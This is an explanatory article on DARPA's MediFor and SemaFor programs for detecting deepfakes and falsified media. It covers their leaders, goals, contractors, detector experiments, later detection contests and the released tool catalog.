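# The leaders of DARPA's Semantic Forensics program on detecting AI-generated media

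## The program and the people who ran it

Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology research for the Defense Department. It ran from 2020 to September 2024. Companies and universities funded by DARPA built software to detect manipulated and AI-generated media, trace where it came from and judge why someone had made it. SemaFor grew out of an earlier program, Media Forensics (MediFor), which David Doermann started. Matt Turek took over MediFor in 2018, designed SemaFor and ran it until 2022. Wil Corvey ran it from then on.

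DARPA was founded in 1958. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Turek traced the agency's origin to the shock of the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The size of the payload alarmed the US government more than the launch itself, because it implied that the Soviet Union might be able to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. DARPA's mission is to prevent such surprises and to create its own. MediFor and SemaFor belonged to one of its six technical offices, the Information Innovation Office (I2O), which works on AI, cybersecurity, and tools for recognizing manipulated media.

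Most ideas at DARPA come from its program managers, who propose research programs, choose the teams and direct them for a limited term. Doermann described the job in UMIACS's *Integrating Science with Service* (2018), an article by the University of Maryland computing institute where he had worked for more than 20 years. New managers get a badge that shows their leaving date, four years away. They do no research themselves, but they set out their vision of a problem, other people solve it, and "you have a big checkbook." Because the term is fixed, programs pass from one manager to another. Doermann inherited a voice-analysis program and left MediFor to a successor.

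### Four tasks and one news story

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Forgers do not always need AI. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020), a review of the field, mentions a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that someone had slowed down so that she seemed drunk or confused. DARPA's programs covered all falsified media, meaning anything that a person or a machine has manipulated or generated.

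SemaFor's teams had four tasks: detection, attribution, characterization, and gathering evidence to support the other three. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Turek (2019) illustrated these tasks with an invented news story, bylined Bob Smith of NewsWire and dated April 1, 2019. The text says that a vast, violent group gathered in front of the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest cuts in Social Security. An image, a video and an audio clip accompany the text, but in the audio a speaker welcomes a cheering crowd and thanks them for coming out on a beautiful spring day.

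Detection means deciding whether a piece of media is authentic, manipulated or AI-generated. Here the software extracts people, places and events from each component and compares them. The word "protest" fits the pictures and the sound, but "violent group" does not, and the text's mention of rain conflicts with the speaker's remark about the weather. A mismatch may also occur because the software fails to recognize something in a picture that the text correctly mentions. Turek therefore asked bidders how their algorithms would tell a real contradiction from an extraction failure.

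Attribution means inferring where media came from and whether that matches the claimed source. In Turek's example, an article about a protest is credited to Bob Smith of NewsWire, a technology reporter who does not cover protests. The article's vocabulary suggests a different author, and NewsWire normally uses images in another style, so the claimed source is wrong.

Characterization means inferring why someone made or altered the media, above all whether the purpose was malicious. Turek considered the purpose malicious if it was to cause a negative reaction in the real world, as when someone falsifies a story to make it more polarizing and more likely to go viral. The invented story counts as malicious because its parts contradict one another in many places, nothing supports the word "violent", and it uses the name of a credible outlet. A careless reporter could produce some of the same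 signs, so the inference is much less certain than a finding that two components are inconsistent. Characterization was also the least developed of the tasks, and Turek marked every item under it as absent in a chart of existing capabilities.

The remaining task is to assemble the evidence, because an analyst who receives only a suspicion score cannot check it. SemaFor's system was to combine the scores of many algorithms into one, show which passages and images produced it, and put the most worrying items at the top of the analyst's queue.

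### Doermann and MediFor

In *Statement for the Record*, Doermann (2019) told the House intelligence committee how the earlier program came about. When he got the chance to join DARPA in late 2013, photo-editing tools were multiplying, many of them for good purposes, and adversaries were using manipulated media increasingly often. The government's skilled image analysts worked by hand and could not keep up, and no one in government was actively pursuing automated tools to detect the fakes.

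DARPA made its plans public in September 2015. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015) cited a well-known Iranian photograph of a 2008 missile test, which ran on American front pages before anyone found that it was doctored. Few commercial tools existed, and DARPA complained that analysts relied so heavily on personal experience that their work was "more art than science." DARPA issued the formal call for proposals on September 29, according to HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), an entry in a database of government contracts.

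Research began in 2016. In June of that year, PAR Government Systems, a contractor in Rome, New York, won $7.2 million to supply software and hardware (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Par Government Systems to help DARPA authenticate intelligence images and video*, 2016). The UMIACS article dates the launch to "five" years before July 2018 and links it to images and videos from terrorist organizations. That motive is compatible with Doermann's testimony. The date is too early for the program itself, but Doermann may have had the idea by then. MediFor still had a demonstration day in 2020, which Fiscus, Guan and colleagues documented for the US standards institute NIST in *Open Media Forensics Challenge 2020* (2020).

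By the time Doermann left, 13 organizations were working on MediFor and had produced more than 100 algorithms. Together these could process tens of thousands of images and produce a report on them, but Doermann wanted the system to handle millions. The system also had a civilian use at the National Institutes of Health, which was looking for doctored images in research results.

MediFor sorted its checks into three kinds, which Verdoliva explains in detail. One kind, digital integrity, concerns traces in the file. Most cameras have a filter over the sensor, so each sensor element records only red, green or blue light, and the camera calculates the missing colors from neighboring elements. This calculation leaves a faint, regular pattern across the picture that differs between camera models. If a forger pastes in a face from another camera's photograph, the pattern inside the face does not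 match the pattern around it. JPEG compression also leaves traces. It processes a picture in small blocks whose edges form a grid invisible to the eye, and the grid of a pasted object usually does not line up with the grid around it.

An image has physical integrity if it is consistent with the laws of physics. In a real photograph, shadows must match the position of the light, and the perspective must be the same throughout. One MediFor algorithm compared the lighting on different faces, and another compared the directions of shadows. When Verdoliva wrote, careful forgers were already learning to avoid such mistakes, and tests of digital integrity were far more common than tests of physical integrity.

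A picture lacks semantic integrity if its meaning conflicts with its context or with evidence from related sources. For example, an investigator may find near-identical copies of an object in the picture elsewhere on the web, a hint that someone copied it from there.

MediFor combined the three kinds of check because they fail in different circumstances. For example, heavy compression can hide digital traces but leave a wrong shadow visible. According to GovCIO's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, the program used separate fusion algorithms to merge the findings into a numerical measure of integrity, which analysts could use to filter large collections. DARPA later passed MediFor algorithms to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center for assessment.

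### Turek and the design of SemaFor

Turek joined DARPA in July 2018, the month Doermann's departure became public. He had worked on medical imaging at General Electric, then spent about ten years at Kitware, a small computer-vision company, where he led a team working on recognizing objects and behavior in video. Much of its money came from DARPA and other defense agencies, so he already knew DARPA as a funder. At DARPA he took over MediFor and also managed programs on explainable AI and common sense in machines.

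Doermann had told Congress that when MediFor was first conceived, he lost sleep over the possibility that an adversary might one day synthesize a whole event, with pictures from several angles, video that seemed to come from different devices, and matching text. Turek built SemaFor around that threat. His briefing to bidders showed fake events at scale, with the same protest story generated repeatedly in text, sound and pictures. It also showed targeted attacks on individuals that used forged evidence of drug use or foreign contacts.

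MediFor had dealt with images and video. SemaFor added text and audio and, more importantly, compared all four with one another. It also took on attribution and intent. MediFor had already included semantic checks, but SemaFor made them central. In announcing the program, DARPA (2019) explained that statistical methods had caught some forgeries but would not be enough against newer generators. According to *SemaFor*, DARPA's web page for the program, a forger with modest extra computing power or data can often fool a detector that relies on statistical fingerprints. Generators that learn from examples were still prone to semantic errors, such as mismatched earrings on a face, and Turek was betting that a forger would struggle to get every such detail right.

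He also set numerical targets for the four-year program, which had phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. In the first phase, a detector had to catch 80 percent of falsified items while wrongly flagging 10 percent of authentic ones. By the third phase, it had to catch 90 percent and wrongly flag 5 percent. The same targets applied to attribution. Accuracy in ranking items by degree of malice had to rise from 70 to 85 percent. Turek's briefing listed human detection of deepfakes at 60 percent. Image detectors on their own already met the first-phase target, so the difficulty was meeting it across several media at once, first in single news articles and later in social media posts, technical propaganda and collections of stories about one event.

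Even a detector that met the final target, finding 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flagging 5 percent of authentic items, would have left people with plenty to do. If 1,000 of 100,000 items were fake, it would find 900 of them but also flag 4,950 authentic items, so more than five in every six alarms would be false. Turek therefore emphasized ranking and explanation.

### The teams and the money

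DARPA (2021) named the organizations doing SemaFor's research, which it calls performers, in March 2021, when some of the contracts were already more than half a year old. Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley each led a team that wrote algorithms for detection, attribution and characterization. Turek had left Kitware in 2018. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories was responsible for the supporting evidence and for the prototype system that everyone's algorithms had to fit into.

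Another group had to anticipate what forgers would do. Google, contracting through the reseller Carahsoft, described disinformation threats to large internet platforms. NVIDIA contributed algorithms for generating media and advised on what its upcoming hardware would make possible. New York University connected the program with the city's media industry, and Accenture Federal Services assessed how the tools would work at the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which led the effort against foreign disinformation. Systems & Technology Research also worked on threats and on test problems based on what an adversary might do.

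PAR Government Systems, already a MediFor contractor, collected the data and ran the evaluations. Turek's rules for bidders kept the program's roles separate. The evaluator could not also build detectors or the prototype, and no institution could win awards for both algorithms and system integration. The teams that designed the threats could take on other parts of the work only with a plan for managing conflicts of interest. Without these rules, a company might have graded its own detector or trained it on forgeries it had prepared for the test.

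Only some of the programs' costs are on record. DARPA's *Tactical Technology*, a chapter of the Pentagon's February 2018 budget request, lists $19.1 million for MediFor in fiscal year 2017, $28.9 million in 2018 and a request for $23.0 million in 2019. DARPA attributed the drop to a shift from development to testing. DARPA (2019) declined to tell SemaFor bidders how much money it had set aside for each technical area.

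Individual SemaFor contracts give some idea of the program's scale. SRI's was worth $11 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI to develop new algorithms to help detect and defeat false information*. The Pentagon announced $11.9 million for PAR in June 2020, in a notice reproduced by HigherGov, and DARPA had received 37 bids under that solicitation. Systems & Technology Research got $4.8 million in August 2020, according to SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024). In August 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory placed a $19.3 million order on DARPA's behalf for Lockheed Martin to finish the prototype, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024). These four awards total about $47 million, but they don't establish SemaFor's total cost because they leave out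 most of the teams and record money committed rather than spent.

### The handover to Corvey

Turek ran SemaFor for only part of its duration. He served as acting deputy director of I2O from June to October 2021 and became deputy director in May 2022. DARPA's *Dr. Matt Turek*, a speaker page for a series of events that autumn, already lists SemaFor among the programs he "previously managed."

Turek's career had been in images and video, but his successor, Corvey, was a computational linguist. That made him a natural choice for a program that had added text to MediFor's pictures. Corvey had joined DARPA as a program manager in June 2020, after working for the Defense Department on searching and processing text in many languages. DARPA's *Dr. William Corvey* lists a joint doctorate in linguistics and cognitive science and a first degree in Spanish literature and creative writing.

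The exact day Corvey took over from Turek is uncertain. DARPA scheduled Turek to present SemaFor on September 13, 2022, four months after his promotion, and Corvey to present it on October 26. By June 2023, DARPA's podcast episode *Demystifying deepfakes* (2023) had introduced Corvey as the program's manager. Turek therefore deserves credit for the program's design, its choice of teams and roughly its first two years. Corvey directed the second half, including the open competition of 2024 and the start of the program's transfer to outside users.

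Doermann moved to the University at Buffalo in August 2018. When he testified in June 2019, he was a professor there and director of its Artificial Intelligence Institute. Turek was still deputy director of I2O when he spoke at CSIS in March 2024, and Corvey remained SemaFor's program manager until it ended in September 2024. These records do not show what posts the three hold in late 2026. On May 20, 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that I2O, their old office, was once again the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name from earlier in the agency's history, with Patrick Lincoln as its director.

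## Two tests of the detectors: an unreleased image generator and impersonated leaders

Turek built SemaFor on the premise that forging media convincingly is harder than catching the forgery. A forger must get every meaningful detail right, while a defender needs to find only one or a very few mistakes. Route Fifty's *DARPA's disinformation detector* quoted the argument from DARPA's 2019 call for proposals.

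DARPA's example of such a mistake, the face with mismatched earrings, came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two competing neural networks. One produces images and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs, so the first gradually learns to produce images that pass as real. It learns what earrings look like, but it isn't required to draw a matching pair. Generated eyes can be mismatched too. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) shows one face from a GAN and one from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Both faces have pupils of different shapes and eyes of different colors. Software can look for these differences and also compare the reflections in the two eyes, which should show the same scene when a person looks straight at the camera.

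### Objections to the premise

Turek allowed for the fact that generators improve. In DARPA's 2021 announcement of the research teams, he said only that it was "currently" very difficult for a generator to get all the semantics right. Some errors have lasted. *CO-SPY* (2025), which presents a detector of synthetic images, still lists the number of fingers on a hand among its useful clues.

Other errors are disappearing. In *Semantic Manipulation Localization*, Tan, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe that many edits now change an object's state or attributes without leaving obvious traces in the pixels, and that the altered part stays consistent with its surroundings. They conclude that detectors need more semantic analysis, which supports Turek's choice of direction. But their observation also weakens the premise that a fake contains mistakes. If the altered object fits its surroundings, the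 picture may contain none, and a defender has to look for a contradiction elsewhere, such as in a second photograph or a weather record.

In *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021) raised a different objection, that the meaning of an image can hint at forgery but not rigorously prove it. Authentic photographs sometimes show improbable things too. Bammey and colleagues compared a purely semantic argument to the reasoning of the mathematician in Bertolt Brecht's play about Galileo, who distrusts the telescope because it shows stars he believes cannot exist.

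They also built forgeries that no semantic check could catch. They processed the same raw photograph in two ways, for example with different levels of noise or compression, and pasted a piece of one version into the other. This leaves the scene unchanged and alters only the traces in the file.

This objection matters less if analysts use the software only to decide what to look at first, as Turek intended for SemaFor's scores, but it matters a great deal if one oddity is enough for a verdict. A hypothetical system might run 20 independent checks on every item, with each check wrongly flagging 1 percent of authentic items. If a single flag counted as proof, the system would label about 18 percent of authentic items as fake.

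### The StyleGAN3 experiment

SemaFor's threat analysts considered what would happen if an adversary developed a new kind of GAN in private, leaving defenders with no sample images to learn from. NVIDIA could imitate that situation because it had not yet released its generator StyleGAN3. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that Turek co-wrote, SemaFor's teams had no training images from StyleGAN3 and no knowledge of its design. NVIDIA held the generator back until the detectors were available, and both came out on the same day.

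The paper reports an AUC above 0.99. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random authentic item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The test images came from NVIDIA. Luebke (2021) reports in *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* that the company had developed StyleGAN3 with a public collection of 70,000 images. NVIDIA gave the researchers another 27,000 unpublished images from the same source, along with images generated by StyleGAN3. Edward Delp, who led Purdue's team, said that working so closely with the people who build generators had let his group build better and more robust detectors.

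The winning detector came from the Politecnico di Milano, with funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* (Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combines five neural networks of the same type, each trained on a different set of images. The sets differed in subject, with some containing only animal faces and others only photographs of people, in whether they included JPEG compression, and in which older generators made the fakes. The researchers hoped that each network would pick up slightly different traces, so that the combined detector would depend less on those left by any one generator.

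Each network examines about 200 squares from an image, each 128 pixels wide, and scores every square as real or synthetic. If even one square looks synthetic, the network classifies the whole image as synthetic. The detector then averages the five networks' scores. Mandelli and colleagues chose the one-square rule because the networks can learn from plenty of authentic photographs but not from generators that do not exist yet. A finding that every square looks real is therefore fairly trustworthy. When they required 5, 10 or 25 synthetic-looking squares instead, the detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more fakes.

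The test covered photographs of human faces, faces in works of art, and animal faces, along with images that StyleGAN3 generated of each kind. NVIDIA had also resized and compressed some of the synthetic human faces, as often happens to pictures online. The detector reached an AUC of 0.9995 over the whole test. The table shows AUCs for three of the five networks and for the combination, on images from one of StyleGAN3's two configurations.

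| What the network learned from | Animal faces | Human faces | Human faces, resized and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces, no compression | 0.9954 | 0.9999 | 0.4218 |
| Animal faces and faces in art, no compression | 0.9755 | 0.9999 | 0.8432 |
| Photographs of human faces, with compression | 0.6021 | 0.9998 | 0.9997 |
| All five networks combined | 0.9991 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

Resizing and compression barely affected the combined detector, but they caused one of its networks, which was trained only on uncompressed animal faces, to do worse than chance on the compressed portraits. The combined detector still worked because other networks in it were trained on compressed images.

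The same network also shows what the detector responds to. Its training here included no human faces, yet it separated real from synthetic human faces almost perfectly when the images were uncompressed. It must have relied on traces that the generator leaves in the pixels whatever the subject, not on how people look. A square 128 pixels wide would also rarely contain both of a woman's earrings. SemaFor's best-known detection result is therefore a success for digital integrity checks, which MediFor already used, and is little evidence on whether semantic errors give defenders an advantage. The detector does use a version of the one-error rule, but applies it to patches of pixels.

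Other teams did less well. Kitware (2021) reported an AUC of 0.92 for its detector on the StyleGAN3 images. *GAN-Scanner*, by Yaser Yacoob of the University of Maryland, describes a different approach. The software tries to recreate a face with StyleGAN2, the previous generator. If the copy is nearly perfect, a GAN probably made the original, because real faces are slightly harder to reproduce. Luebke credited GAN-Scanner with up to 95 percent accuracy on StyleGAN3. Yacoob reports much lower figures for a version frozen in early 2021, which caught 60 to 83 percent of StyleGAN3 images, depending on the settings, and 42 to 67 percent after rescaling and compression. Yacoob mentions later improvements, which may account for some of the gap. GAN-Scanner is an exception to the public release, since Yacoob offers it only to organizations that handle images in the public interest, not to individuals.

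StyleGAN3 was new to the detectors, but the Milan team had trained on images from StyleGAN3's direct predecessor, StyleGAN2, and on real pictures from the same three collections that supplied the test. A private generator built by a foreign intelligence service might have much less in common with anything the defenders had seen. A detector that works on one generator can also fail on a related one. GAN-Scanner caught more than 96 percent of the fakes in two sets made with StyleGAN2, but only 27 to 38 percent of those from a slimmed-down variant called MobileStyleGAN.

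### What a high AUC leaves open

To use a detector, someone has to choose a score above which it raises an alarm. When fakes are rare, most alarms can be false, even if the detector meets SemaFor's final target. The AUC does not account for how rare fakes are.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common fakes are, even when its AUC stays the same. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flag 3 percent of authentic images. If half of 10,000 images are fake, 97 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 100 are fake, it catches 95 of them but also flags 297 of the 9,900 authentic images, so only 24 percent of its 392 alarms are correct.

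Measured error rates can be worse. With the settings that produced the fewest false alarms, GAN-Scanner wrongly flagged about 7 percent of NVIDIA's 27,000 unreleased photographs and caught 60 percent of StyleGAN3's uncompressed images. At those rates, the same 10,000 images would produce about 780 alarms, and only 60 of them would be for generated images.

False alarms may also be more common outside the laboratory. In *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection*, VidalMata, Saboia and colleagues (2023) studied a related task, locating edited areas in a picture, and found that the software often marks images that nobody has tampered with as manipulated. Social media platforms compress and filter almost everything users upload, and the software can flag the effects as tampering. Researchers had paid little attention to these false alarms because they usually tested such tools only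 on pictures that someone had altered.

### Models of a single person

A detector that relies on pixel traces cannot catch a human impersonator, because an ordinary camera recorded the video. MediFor and SemaFor also developed person-of-interest models, which test whether the person on screen behaves like the person they appear to be. Christodorescu and colleagues call these models one of the programs' particularly compelling results and trace them to papers that Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues published in 2019 and 2020.

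A model of this kind needs about an hour of authentic video of one person. Software records the position of the head and the movements of the facial muscles, which it sorts into standard units such as raising the eyebrows. The model learns patterns typical of that person, which might include tilting the head while pressing the lips together. The software then checks whether the movements in a new video fit these patterns. If a forger puts a leader's face on an actor, much of the movement is still the actor's.

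According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the models could distinguish the real person from impersonators, deepfakes, and deepfakes that used an impersonator. They give no error rates, so it is unclear how often a model would reject a genuine speech. GovCIO reported that DARPA built the models into a software tool for checking videos of high-profile people such as the president.

These models fit Turek's premise better than the StyleGAN3 detectors because they compare a video with independent knowledge about its subject. A forger who has copied the face perfectly can still get the mannerisms wrong. The models also learn from authentic video of the person, so a new generator does not automatically make them obsolete.

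Each person needs a separate model, and few people outside public life have the hour of suitable footage needed to build one. In 2024 Christodorescu and colleagues still saw a need for research to cover a broader range of camera angles and to add gestures, posture and speech. A model based only on head and face movements cannot detect a forged telephone call. People's behavior may also change with age, illness or the occasion, and a model would have to allow for that without missing too many fakes.

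### Judging intent

SemaFor showed the least progress on characterization. In the March 2024 CSIS interview, with a few months of the program left, Turek called malicious purpose "super difficult to define" and said characterization was probably the program's hardest problem. The progress he mentioned was on a taxonomy of malicious uses. He gave no figure to compare with his 2019 target of 85 percent accuracy in ranking items by malice.

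Similarly, the 2022 Purdue survey by Bhagtani and colleagues lists characterization among the four goals of media forensics but covers only the other three: detecting a manipulation, locating it and attributing it.

The problem is difficult partly because most of the evidence lies outside the file. VidalMata and colleagues point out that people use the same editing techniques for entertainment and for deception. A face swap in a comedy sketch and one in a fraudulent advertisement may leave identical traces, and the difference lies in who published it, with what caption and for what audience. The problem was still worth attempting because Christodorescu and colleagues expected AI-generated media to become common and perhaps predominant. An alarm for every synthetic image would then be useless, and analysts would need help finding the harmful ones.

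### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The StyleGAN3 result dates from 2021, and unusual conditions made it possible. Cozzolino, Nagano and colleagues warned in 2023 that image detectors usually achieve excellent results under ideal conditions and rarely match them in the real world. Defenders seldom see a generator's output before its release. In *Model uses real image to train AI to look for fakes* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026), a researcher at the university explains that when a new generator launches, its images can reach social media before anyone has been able to train a detector on them.

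Researchers there now assess detectors with two measures in addition to accuracy. The first, reliability, is high if a detector is accurate and shows little uncertainty, and it indicates how far users can trust the detector with new generators. The second estimates how the detector would perform on a future generator that differs from those in its training. The StyleGAN3 experiment could test this for only one generator.

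StyleGAN3 still appears in detection research. In *Enhancing Deepfake Detection*, Hafezi, Shahra and colleagues (2026) describe unseen generators with fewer visible flaws as a key difficulty and investigate whether adding StyleGAN3 images to the training data helps. SemaFor's experiment had not allowed training on StyleGAN3 images.

Test collections have become much broader. *CO-SPY* covers 22 generators and five sets of real images, and adds 50,000 synthetic images gathered from the internet. Its detector combines semantic clues with pixel traces and adjusts the weight given to each. With identical training, its average accuracy was roughly 11 to 34 percent better than existing methods. This supports using both kinds of clue, as the earlier results also suggest, since each kind fails on forgeries that the other might catch.

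Researchers have also continued to work on comparing text with pictures, the central task in Turek's original briefing. In *Evidence-Grounded Forensic Reasoning for Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, Yeh, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model that handles both language and images. They found that such models can produce plausible explanations unrelated to the part of the picture they marked as fake. Their system therefore has to name the suspicious face or words first, then describe the picture and the text separately, compare them, and cite evidence from the places it named. Training rewards the system when the evidence and the location agree. SemaFor's analysts would have needed the same safeguard, because a persuasive explanation of the wrong thing is worse than a score with no explanation.

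NVIDIA announced a video detector for media organizations at the SIGGRAPH conference in 2026. It reached up to 94 percent accuracy in the company's internal tests, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's deepfake detector reaches up to 94% accuracy* (2026). *NVIDIA's Deepfake Detector Hits 92% Accuracy* (2026), from the less established website Live in the Future, reports 92 percent accuracy on uncompressed footage and 82 percent after the compression that the major platforms apply. If 1 in 100 videos were fake and the detector made mistakes equally often on real and fake videos, about 14 percent of the videos it flagged would be fake at 94 percent accuracy, and about 4 percent at 82 percent.

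## The open competition and the handover of the tools

DARPA uses the word "transition" for passing a program's results to the agencies, companies or researchers who will use them. It announced SemaFor's transition on March 14, 2024, six months before the program ended. The announcement, *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024), covered a catalog of open-source tools and a public competition, the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations (AI FORCE). Before the competition, only SemaFor's own performers could take part in its evaluations, as Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues note in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025).

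### The four AI FORCE challenges

The organizers planned to publish a new task every four weeks. In the first, dated May 6 to June 30, 2024, SemaFor asked entrants to build a model that separates fully synthetic images from authentic ones. The authentic images could include photographs edited without AI, so a detector could not succeed by flagging every sign of alteration. The task was therefore narrower than SemaFor's own, and the doctored Iranian missile photograph of 2008 would have counted as authentic.

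The second challenge, on attribution, ran from June 3 to June 26. Entrants had to work out which base model, a general-purpose generator that other people adapt for their own uses, had produced a synthetic image. The task covered only known, publicly available models, which excludes any generator that a foreign intelligence service keeps to itself. A correct answer would identify the software but not the person who used it.

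SemaFor's *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* describes a challenge that the organizers planned for July 2024. A talking-head avatar shows one person's face moving to match the movements of someone in front of a camera. Entrants had to decide whether the person shown or someone else, the "puppeteer," was controlling the avatar. Companies already make authorized avatars for video meetings and training courses, so finding that a video is synthetic does not settle whether it is fraudulent. Knowing who controls the avatar does not fully settle it either. An actor may let a studio's staff animate their likeness, and the correct answer would then be "someone else" even though everyone had consented.

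The last of the four, planned for August 2024, was on speech. According to SemaFor's *Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Audio*, entrants had to tell AI-generated voices from recordings of people, whether or not the generated voice imitated a real person. The organizers also wanted to know whether processing a genuine recording makes it harder to tell from a generated one.

The challenge descriptions give tasks and dates but not the test data, the scoring rule or the number of entrants. Nobody appears to have published results for any of the four challenges. DARPA still called the competition "ongoing" in March 2025. In August 2026 the page for the second challenge showed no results and listed only the first two challenges, so it is unclear whether the third and fourth took place.

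### UL's institute and the SAFE contests

On March 5, 2025, DARPA announced a cooperative research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes (*Furthering deepfake defenses*, 2025). DSRI was to take over management of AI FORCE, announce its results and award research grants at academic conferences. Corvey considered DSRI an ideal fit because its mission is to test products in light of the social and technical environment where people will use them.

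DSRI has since supported several detection contests under a different name, SAFE, and two of them have detailed published results. The paper on the video contest does not mention AI FORCE, so these look like new contests run by some of the same people rather than the missing AI FORCE results.

The first SAFE contest, in 2025, dealt with synthetic speech. Its organizers came from DSRI, Drexel University, the company Aptima, and Systems & Technology Research, which had worked on threats for SemaFor. Entrants submitted their software without seeing any of the test data, and the organizers ran it on identical computers with no internet connection. The authentic material was 4,200 clips from 21 sources in six languages, including podcasts, telephone calls and digitized cassettes. Thirteen speech generators produced the 2,600 fakes for the basic task. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions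 in the first round.

The organizers scored entries by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of authentic items correctly accepted. They set the difficulty of the basic task using two SemaFor audio detectors, which each scored 0.83 on it. The winning team, from the Politecnico di Milano, scored 0.87, and the other four teams in the top five scored between 0.67 and 0.77. SemaFor's audio detectors were evidently still competitive in 2025, although the comparison may not be quite even because the organizers used those detectors in designing the task.

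A second contest, on video, ran for 90 days in 2025, and the University of Naples Federico II won. In *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026) explain how they kept subject matter from revealing which videos were fake. They gave ten generators a still frame and a written description from each of 100 real videos, so that the fakes showed the same kinds of scenes as the real ones. Three further generators supplied synthetic videos of driving scenes, indoor workspaces and people talking.

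The table shows how the winning teams did in the two contests.

| Test material | Fakes caught | Authentic items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, as generated | 79% | 5% |
| Speech, after compression, resampling and similar processing | 67% | 7% |
| Speech, deliberately disguised | 39% | 8% |
| Video, as generated | 84% | 12% |
| Video, after compression, resizing and similar processing | 66% | 18% |

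In the speech contest the organizers processed only the fakes, so the results do not show how often that processing would cause a false alarm on a genuine recording. The video contest did test this, and both false alarms and missed fakes rose. None of the video detectors worked well at a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, and Trapeznikov and colleagues conclude that internet-scale detection would still overwhelm users with false alarms.

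The choice of authentic material also affected the results. The Milan team had trained its video detector on output from more than 45 generators and came second overall. But when the authentic clips came from car dashboard cameras, the detector's AUC was 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

Several leading teams trained their detectors by running real pictures through part of a generator, which compressed each one and then rebuilt it. The copy has the same content as the original, so the detector can learn only from the traces that the rebuilding leaves, which have little to do with meaning. The organizers also remark that newer generators increasingly defeat checks for semantic inconsistencies, which is a further difficulty for Turek's premise.

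The Digital Safety Research Institute's (DSRI) next contest returned to edited pictures. Entrants uploaded their detectors to the institute's testing platform, which ran them on private data. The detectors had to determine whether an image had been altered and, if so, the type of alteration and its location. According to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026), a team from the university won every task in March 2026. The team included Sara Mandelli, lead author of the paper on the winning StyleGAN3 detector.

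### The catalog

DARPA credited its two forensics programs with hundreds of "analytics and methods." SemaFor's *About Analytic Catalog* (2024) lists 17. Six deal with synthetic speech, and most of the others look for generated or altered images, AI-written text or manipulated faces in video. Two concern language models and misinformation. Kitware contributed several of the tools, according to its *Open Source Tools for Fighting Disinformation*.

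One tool infers which news website an article came from. Many websites use distinctive settings to compress the pictures they publish, so the tool compares the settings in an article's images with those of 30 known outlets. It can only choose among those 30, so it would attribute a forgery from anywhere else to one of them.

That tool handles articles with pictures, but it analyzes compression rather than the article's meaning. None of the 17 descriptions mentions checking a text against a picture, which had been SemaFor's central task. Companies and researchers who rely on the catalog therefore get individual detectors rather than the combined system SemaFor set out to build.

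At least eight of the tools carry the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. For four of the speech detectors, the catalog lists the source code only as "To be published soon."

Many of the tools were already old at the launch. The tool that attributes images to particular GANs was trained on generators that predate StyleGAN3 and diffusion models. The tool that detects pasted-in image regions dates from December 2020. One text detector covers generators up to GPT-3.5, although users can retrain it on newer ones.

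DARPA promised to add tools as they matured, and Kitware planned to contribute more. On the site's home page, SemaFor's *What is Semantic Forensics?*, the maintainers promise continual updates and ask visitors to check back often. Yet in January 2026 the catalog still listed March 19, 2024, as the date of its last update, and the code for the four speech detectors was still to come. Nobody seems to have maintained the catalog since the week of its launch, though individual researchers may have updated their own code elsewhere. A non-government host runs the site, and according to a notice there, DARPA does not exercise editorial control over all of its contents.

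### Transfers within the government

The earliest transfer on record was of MediFor algorithms to the Joint AI Center, which later became part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek said in the CSIS interview that the purpose was to assess the algorithms and demonstrate them "across the force." The interviewer, Gregory Allen, had worked at the center and called it a customer of MediFor. This is good evidence that the center received and wanted the algorithms. Neither man described how the algorithms performed in the assessment or mentioned analysts using them in daily work. Turek added that collaboration with the successor office had deepened, but his example was a different DARPA program, which protects AI systems against deception.

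SemaFor had potential government users from early on. In 2021 Turek told GovCIO that DARPA was working closely with partners in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, federal law enforcement and the Department of Health and Human Services. The State Department's Global Engagement Center was another prospective user. But the program had three years left at that point, and its prototype was still unfinished in August 2024.

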